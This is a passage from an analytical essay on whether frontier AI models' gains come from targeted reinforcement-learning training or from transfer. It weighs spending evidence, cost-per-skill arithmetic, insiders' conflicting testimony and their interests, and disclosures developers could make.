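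We should therefore change our minds only slightly when we hear about large contracts. Suppose the probability of such spending is 0.95 if targeted training explains most successes and 0.8 if transfer does. If we start from even odds, learning of the spending raises the probability of the targeted-training view to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.8), or 54%. Somewhat different numbers are defensible, but the probability would rise much further only if heavy spending were unlikely under transfer.

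Even if developers expect poor generalisation, they may be wrong. Their purchases are evidence of what they believe, and they may know more than outsiders, but they also copy one another and buy things that turn out to be useless. One researcher told Barber and Denain that there are many bad environments because people use AI to build quick copies of websites, and the copies don't work properly.

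### The cost of the next skill

The cost of each further skill would be better evidence, since it should stay about the same under targeted training and fall under transfer.

Suppose a developer teaches a model ten office skills of similar difficulty, buying tasks until the model succeeds at each skill 90% of the time. The first skill takes 1,000 tasks at $1,000 each. Under targeted training, every other skill takes the same number at the same price. Under transfer, we assume each skill needs 20% fewer tasks than the one before. The last column shows the transfer case if the price of a task also doubled after every four skills because developers needed harder and harder tasks.

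| Skill | Targeted training, steady prices | Transfer, steady prices | Transfer, rising prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 2 | $1,000,000 | $800,000 | $951,000 |
| 3 | $1,000,000 | $640,000 | $905,000 |
| 4 | $1,000,000 | $512,000 | $861,000 |
| 5 | $1,000,000 | $410,000 | $819,000 |
| 6 | $1,000,000 | $328,000 | $779,000 |
| 7 | $1,000,000 | $262,000 | $741,000 |
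| 8 | $1,000,000 | $210,000 | $705,000 |
| 9 | $1,000,000 | $168,000 | $671,000 |
| 10 | $1,000,000 | $134,000 | $638,000 |
| Total | $10 million | $4.5 million | $8.1 million |

If the price per task stays constant, the tenth skill costs $1 million under targeted training and $134,000 under transfer. If the price rises, transfer is much harder to detect from spending, because the tenth skill costs nearly two thirds as much as the first even though it takes only 134 tasks instead of 1,000.

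Lower spending on training tasks would not necessarily show that models generalise better, either. A reader who commented on Dwarkesh's essay imagined a large group of AI agents that noticed which skills they lacked, built the necessary environments and trained in them. The price of each new skill could then fall sharply, even if the models needed as much practice as before. A fair test should therefore count the tasks a model needs to reach a fixed standard, regardless of their cost.

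The order in which a developer trains the skills also matters. Starting with the easiest would hide some of the transfer, and training similar skills one after another would exaggerate it. Choosing the order at random could avoid both problems. The developer should also start every comparison from the same pre-trained model. Otherwise the later skills might need less practice only because its pre-training had improved in the meantime, which would be transfer from pre-training rather than from the other skills.

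No developer has published such figures, as far as is publicly known. Rising sales of environments can't replace them, because total spending depends on both the number of skills developers teach and the cost of each. If skills became cheaper, developers might teach so many more that total spending rose. Andrew Ho, a former OpenAI researcher, expects $100 billion to go into training data, but we couldn't work out the cost of an additional skill from that total.

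Halluminate's chief executive says that environments must become about twice as complex every six to eight months to keep improving the best models. This suggests that further progress in finance is getting more expensive. But the claim concerns one field, where the work given to models keeps getting harder, so we can infer little from it about the cost of starting a new field. He also stands to gain if developers believe they will need more complex environments.

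The companies that build environments could collect better evidence. Developers want tasks that a model sometimes fails, and according to Barber and Denain they might discard a task once the model succeeds about 70% of the time. A company could keep some tasks unsold and test each new model on them. If models often exceeded that success rate on the unsold tasks, and nobody sold training tasks for the same software, the likely reason would be transfer.

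Demand from ordinary companies may also help show how well models generalise. Mercor's co-chief executive, Brendan Foody, says in CNA's *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round* (2026) that every company will need a way to train and evaluate agents on its own work. Mercor forecasts that by 2028 it will earn more from AI start-ups and large businesses than from the developers of large models. If these customers mostly buy training, Dwarkesh will have been right that general models don't pick up company-specific skills well enough. But the forecast could come true even if models generalise well, because the customers might mostly buy evaluations.

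### Computer use

In October 2024 Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer by looking at screenshots. Claude seemed to have acquired this skill cheaply, and Amodei discussed it soon afterwards with the podcaster Lex Fridman in *Dario Amodei Anthropic CEO on Claude AGI the Future of AI Humanity* (2024).

Claude could already interpret images. Anthropic trained it to look at a screenshot, choose where to click or which key to press, and repeat the process with the next screenshot. Amodei said this took "not all that much additional training" and called it "a good example of generalization". The model could fill in spreadsheets, use websites and open programs on Windows, Mac and Linux. He compared a strong pre-trained model to a spacecraft in low Earth orbit, which is halfway to anywhere because escaping the Earth's gravity takes so much of the effort.

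But the model was not yet good at using computers. Amodei said it made mistakes and clicked in the wrong places. On some benchmarks, the success rate had risen from 6% to 14% or 22%, but he wanted it to reach a person's reliability of 80 or 90%. He guessed models would use computers very reliably within a year, and said Anthropic would keep investing heavily in the same training techniques.

Developers then began buying large amounts of practice for their models, and by early 2026 they were paying for copies of Slack, Salesforce and other office software. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex made a large gain on OSWorld-Verified in February but remained short of Amodei's target. OpenAI has not said how much of that gain came from practice at using screens.

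The later purchases don't necessarily prove Amodei wrong about generalisation. A little training may have been enough to turn existing knowledge of images and software into a weak ability to use computers, while reliability took much more. ChinaTalk similarly argues that the first half of an improvement from training is generally much easier than the second. If so, transfer explains most of the success at 22%, and direct practice may explain much of the rise after that. The case also depends on what Amodei meant by "not all that much", since he gave neither the number of tasks nor the cost.

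Developers could learn more about this by training a model to use ten programs and then testing it on an eleventh that it had never practised. The small agents that Xi and colleagues trained improved very little in new environments, but each had practised in only one. If a frontier model could use the eleventh program almost as well as the other ten, developers would have little reason to pay $300,000 for a copy of that program to train on.

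## Why people who have seen the training disagree

People disagree about how far models generalise even when they have worked with a leading developer's training data or seen the results of its unpublished experiments. Some of those who disagree worked on the same series of models at OpenAI.

### Insiders who say that models generalise poorly

Ilya Sutskever co-founded OpenAI and left in 2024 to start a laboratory, Safe Superintelligence (SSI). On 25 November 2025 he told Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He was trying to explain why models do so well on difficult tests but have had much less effect on the economy than their scores suggest. In his example, a programmer asks a model to fix a bug, and it introduces a second one. When the programmer points this out, the model apologises and brings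 back the first.

Sutskever puts part of the blame on how developers choose training tasks. In pre-training they hardly had to choose, because they used all the text they could get, but in RL they have to decide what the model will practise. He thinks researchers inadvertently take ideas from the tests they want the next model to do well on. If the model also generalises poorly, it will score well on those tests but disappoint people who use it at work.

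Sutskever compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, solves every problem available and becomes one of the best. The other practises for only 100 hours and also does very well. Patel thought the second would have the better career, and Sutskever agreed. He said models are like the first student but more extreme, because developers collect every contest problem they can find and then generate more.

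The comparison depends on what the second student knew beforehand. Patel asked about this and suggested that pre-training might amount to 10,000 free hours of practice. Sutskever replied that the student just has "it", like someone he knew at university, but this doesn't explain much.

He makes a better argument later in the interview. Evolution may have prepared people to see and move, so our fast learning in those areas could depend on our ancestors' experience. But our ancestors had no use for programming or advanced maths, and people learn those well too. He infers that people have a better way of learning. He has ideas about what it is, but would not discuss them.

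The Information reported soon afterwards that scepticism about RL was growing among researchers. One of the sceptics was Ashvin Nair, who joined OpenAI in September 2022 and worked on its reasoning models o1 and o3. He then moved to Cursor, which makes software for programmers. In Latent Space's *[State of RL/Reasoning] IMO/IOI Gold, OpenAI o3/GPT-5, and Cursor Composer* (2025), an interview published on 30 December, he says RL can make a model the best in the world at what it practises but "doesn't really generalize" much beyond that.

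In 2022, Nair would have thought AI was solved if a model could win a gold medal at the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. Models have since reached that standard, which most programmers could not reach, yet companies still struggle to automate most programming jobs.

Nair suspects that researchers have collectively fitted their methods to the tests, without anyone cheating. He saw this happen as a doctoral student between 2017 and 2022. Academics kept adding adjustable settings to their RL methods, then chose the values that did best on standard benchmarks. They seemed to be making a lot of progress, but he thinks people now use little of that work.

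He accepts that RL generalises to some extent, but he thinks models can also fail because they lack information the job requires. At OpenAI he studied how training settings should change as RL scales up, which required little code but a year of looking at graphs. A model that had not seen those graphs could not have done his job, however well it generalised.

Jerry Tworek led the development of o1 and o3 as a vice president of research at OpenAI, where he spent seven years. Stellar Moments' *Jerry Tworek on Why Static Models Will Never Be AGI* (2026) summarises an interview he gave on 29 January 2026, shortly after leaving. He said there are "basically no limits" to how much a model can improve at what its developer trains it to do, but that its performance outside its training is "probably not that great". By his account, every laboratory releases a better model each quarter, mostly by using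 more computing power and adding data on whatever the previous model was bad at.

Tworek is less certain than these quotations suggest. He thinks RL may still be at an early stage and that models may generalise better with more of it, though he leans towards thinking a new method is needed. His main complaint, in The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher says current AI models can't learn from mistakes*, is that a model has no good way to update its knowledge when it fails, which is a problem with learning on the job rather than with transfer.

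Andrew Ho left OpenAI on 29 July 2026, after eight months there, to sell RL datasets to AI laboratories. He told Roytburg (*‘I’m just stuck’*, 2026) that models are extraordinarily good at some tasks and bad at closely related ones. He thinks they are better at tasks whose results a computer can easily check, because developers have spent billions of dollars on those tasks.

This is why Ho expects laboratories to spend more than $100 billion on targeted data. The Decoder quotes him explaining that the remaining work is hard to turn into training tasks because watching an expert do a job well may not tell us whether other approaches would have worked. An RL grader has to score those approaches too.

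His example is complex data analysis in biology, where GPT-5.6 Sol succeeds only about 30% of the time. That is weak evidence of poor transfer unless we know how much related training Sol had. Ho worked on this topic at OpenAI, so the company had not ignored it, and the tasks may simply be hard.

### Insiders who report transfer

In a podcast interview on 9 April 2026, transcribed in The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki says there is "a definite transfer from mathematical reasoning to AI research". His reason is that many of OpenAI's best researchers trained as mathematicians or in other theoretical fields. That is evidence about people, who may generalise in ways that models do not.

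He also describes how a model did on First Proof, a set of problems from mathematicians' own unpublished work. The organisers allowed only a week for answers. A colleague began giving the problems by hand to a promising OpenAI model that was still in training. One came from the field of Pachocki's doctorate. He says he has seen the model produce ideas in about an hour that he would have been proud to have in a week or two.

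The model could not have memorised these solutions. But OpenAI had used mathematics as its main guide to progress in reasoning, so the model had probably practised the subject heavily. Its success on these new problems doesn't show that it can do AI research.

The podcast's host suggested that RL still seems to improve models one skill at a time. Pachocki gave no counterexample, but said that a model meant to cure cancer has to learn about the real world, perhaps by running experiments, and that this is compatible with scaling up simple methods. He expects large improvements in medicine, law and finance, and mentioned encouraging signs that OpenAI can extend RL to work that is harder to check. The targeted-training view could also predict these improvements, because the models would be trained in those subjects.

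Yann Dubois also sees both kinds of progress. He co-leads the OpenAI team that combines other teams' improvements into the final training run. In The Transcript Desk's *Why AI Progress Suddenly Feels Real*, an interview from shortly after GPT-5.5's release in 2026, he says that the "broader class of problems" matters more than the exact problems a model practises. A model that is very good at maths contests will probably be good at coding contests too. A model that lacks a skill usually lacks it in every subject and language.

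But Dubois also says that OpenAI has separate teams for particular uses and decides which parts of the economy to prioritise. Collecting the right data is one of its main constraints. When the interviewer asked whether this approach makes models' abilities uneven, he agreed that it is part of the reason.

Amodei of Anthropic has told Patel that he already sees substantial generalisation to tasks a computer can't check. The company says it did not explicitly train Claude Mythos Preview to have its security skills.

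People's views don't simply depend on whether they have left a large laboratory. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, argues in Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made* that AI needs no further breakthroughs to reach human-level general intelligence. That view is compatible with a great deal of targeted training, but not with thinking that the existing methods have failed. According to The Decoder, Tom Zahavy, who works at Google DeepMind, has argued that language models can't invent an explanation that has no precedent in language.

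### How informed people can disagree

An insider's job can determine which successes and failures they notice. Suppose a new model can do 700 of 1,000 kinds of office task without practice. The team that repairs weaknesses works only on the other 300, finds that the model improves only when they add data, and reasonably concludes that models learn what developers train them on. A colleague who tests the finished model on all 1,000 sees mostly successes. Tworek describes the repair work in his account of quarterly releases, while Pachocki was in the tester's position when he watched a model attempt unpublished proofs.

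They also judge models against different baselines. Sutskever compares them with people, such as a teenager who learns to drive in ten hours. Pachocki compares them with earlier OpenAI models, which he remembers being unable to solve simple maths problems. Suppose that older models needed 10,000 practice tasks to learn a new program, current models need 1,000, and an office worker needs ten. One person could correctly say that models have become ten times better at learning, and another could correctly say that they are still 100 times worse than people.

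Some of the disagreement is about which tasks count as similar. Dubois calls it generalisation when a model that practised on maths contests succeeds at coding contests. Nair is struck by how little contest success helps with ordinary programming jobs. Both observations can be true, and both fit experiments in which Hu and colleagues found that RL transferred mainly between subjects with similar patterns of reasoning. An insider who thinks of contests as one broad class of task might describe Dubois's example as targeted training.

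People also use the word "learning" in different senses. Tworek thinks that general intelligence requires continual learning, in which a model permanently updates what it knows. Pachocki says he is "a little confused" by such criticism, because models already learn from the examples and instructions in a prompt, and RL makes them better at it. If a model works out an unfamiliar file format from three examples but has to work it out again the next day, it learned the format by Pachocki's standard but not by Tworek's.

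Few insiders know everything a model was trained on. Dubois says a release might include new work from only half of the specialised teams, and the next might include work from the other half. A member of one team could easily mistake the results of another team's training for transfer. Senior people can be wrong too, as Google's chief executive apparently was about PaLM's Bengali data.

Knowledge of the training also goes out of date. Sutskever had left OpenAI more than a year before he told Patel that companies have teams producing RL environments, and he introduced the claim with "From what I hear". He, Nair and Tworek all spoke before models began to do well on the ARC-AGI-3 games.

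Even someone who had read all the training data might not know which parts mattered. Sutskever says it is very hard to understand how a model relies on its pre-training, so we often can't tell whether it made a mistake because the data gave it too little support. We often can't tell whether the data explains its successes either.

Finally, people who know how a model achieved a result may find it less impressive. Nair says progress at OpenAI felt smooth from the inside because researchers combined many small improvements, while outsiders saw sudden leaps. People who know the process are often right to discount a result, but they can discount it too much. For example, someone who had trained the pigeons of Epstein and colleagues might have overlooked that the birds combined their skills without being taught to.

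### One model, several ways to count

Insiders could know everything about a model's training and still disagree about whether explicit training or generalisation matters more. Suppose a new model improves at 1,000 skills. Its developer targeted 100 of them in training, and each gained 30 percentage points. The other 900 each gained 5 points through transfer.

Transfer supplied 60% of the 7,500 points gained, because the 900 untargeted skills gained 4,500 in total and the 100 targeted skills gained 3,000. Targeted training still looks decisive when skills are compared individually, because a targeted skill gained six times as much on average as an untargeted one.

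There are other reasonable ways to count. The third row of this table assumes that the targeted skills make up half of what customers ask for. The last row assumes that the model started at 60% on every skill and that customers find a skill useful only at 80% or above.

| Way of counting | Targeted training | Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Points gained per skill | 30 | 5 |
| Total points gained | 3,000 | 4,500 |
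| Contribution to the average gain, weighted by use | 15 | 2.5 |
| Skills that become useful | 100 | 0 |

A developer that wants to sell a product might care most about the last row. Dubois says that AI tools become really useful only above a certain level of reliability, which he thinks OpenAI's models reached around December 2025. By that standard, all the useful new skills came from targeted training. Someone who worries about unplanned abilities would care more about the 900 skills that improved unintentionally, especially if another general improvement could make some of them reliable enough to be useful.

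The example also assumes that the targeted skills gained nothing from one another. If 5 of each skill's 30 points came from practice at other skills, transfer would supply 5,000 of the 7,500 points, or two thirds. The team that trained a given skill would see all 30 points and might attribute them all to its own data.

With a real model, some of the 900 small gains might come from a better harness or from direct examples in the pre-training text.

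### What insiders have to gain

Ho's business will do better if laboratories believe they need more data. But he also has about $700,000 of OpenAI shares, which he can't sell until some time after OpenAI goes public. These would probably lose value if investors believed laboratories had to spend another $100 billion on data, so his interests conflict. We can't tell which interest is larger, because his company was a day old when he spoke to Roytburg.

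Nair's employer, Cursor, also benefits if models generalise poorly. It trains its own models for programming, and a specialised company has less to offer if general models will soon do everything well.

The heads of large laboratories have the opposite interest. Pachocki's and Amodei's companies sell general-purpose models, which are more valuable if they can do work that nobody trained them for. The companies also need investors to believe that further spending will produce broad improvements.

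Founders of new laboratories need existing methods to fall short, because investors would otherwise have little reason to fund an alternative. SSI had raised $3 billion by the time of Sutskever's interview. He argued that SSI could compete with companies that spend far more, partly because it was doing something different.

Stellar Moments says that Tworek has no product to sell or position to defend. But he left OpenAI to work on the weakness he describes, so he would benefit if people thought it was important.

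An interest makes testimony weaker evidence because the person might have said the same thing even if it were false. Suppose we start at even odds on whether models generalise poorly. A disinterested insider would say that they do with a probability of 0.8 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false. Hearing this raises our probability to 80%. A person who sells training data might say it with a probability of 0.95 if it is true and 0.7 if it is false. Our probability then rises to

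$$\frac{0.95}{0.95 + 0.7} \approx 0.58$$

So the seller's statement is still some evidence. If the same person instead reported strong transfer, that would be strong evidence. With these numbers, the seller would report strong transfer with a probability of 0.3 if it is true and 0.05 if it is false, so our probability of strong transfer would rise to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.05), or 86%. By the same reasoning, Dubois's remarks about targeted teams and data collection deserve more weight because Dubois's company sells general models.

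An interest can also result from a belief. Nair says that he joined Cursor partly because he thinks RL generalises poorly, and saw a chance there to train models on the work that customers actually do. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes several researchers who left large AI companies to develop alternatives. One is Yann LeCun, who argued for different designs for decades before he left Meta and started a company to build them. The company can't be why he first held that view, which suggests that he is sincere. He could still be wrong, and Transformer finds little hard evidence that scaling up existing methods will soon stop working.

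We should also be careful about judging a view by how many of these researchers hold it. Sutskever, Nair, Tworek and Ho all worked at OpenAI, and the first three were there at the same time. They may have based their opinions on some of the same experiments or persuaded one another. Tworek says that 100 researchers who think the same thing are essentially one researcher. The same caution applies to Pachocki and Dubois, who still work there.

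### What developers could disclose

A developer could make its claims about transfer much easier to check by registering forecasts before it trains a model. An outside organisation could choose 50 skills and, given confidential access to the developer's list of RL environments, confirm that no environment covers them. The developer would then predict the new model's score on each skill. After training, the outside organisation would test the model and publish all 50 results.

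Sceptics could register forecasts for the same skills. If Ho predicted an average gain of 2 points and Pachocki predicted 15, we would learn more from the results than from another round of interviews. Anthropic's statement about Mythos Preview would have been stronger evidence if the company had predicted the model's security skills and shown that its training tasks did not cover them.

Forecasts by outsiders alone would be less useful. Nair recalls a conference where people expected models to score about 20% on a difficult maths test in 2027. He says OpenAI already had models that did better. The published scores would later have surprised these people only because they didn't know such models already existed, so their surprise would not have been evidence of transfer.

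Developers could also publish the number of training tasks in each subject and the share of RL computing used on them. People could then argue from the same facts, even if they still disagreed about what counts as a similar task. A company that wants to keep its priorities secret could let an auditor read the full list of tasks and answer narrower questions, such as whether the model had practised exploiting software flaws.

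OpenAI may already have the data for another test. If a release includes new work from only some of the specialised teams, the company could check how much the model improved in the other teams' areas. Large gains there would suggest transfer or better pre-training, while small gains would support Tworek's view. The comparison would be imperfect because older training data for those areas might still be in the mixture, and the teams that missed the release might be working on harder problems. OpenAI could reduce this difference in difficulty by choosing at random which finished improvements to hold back.
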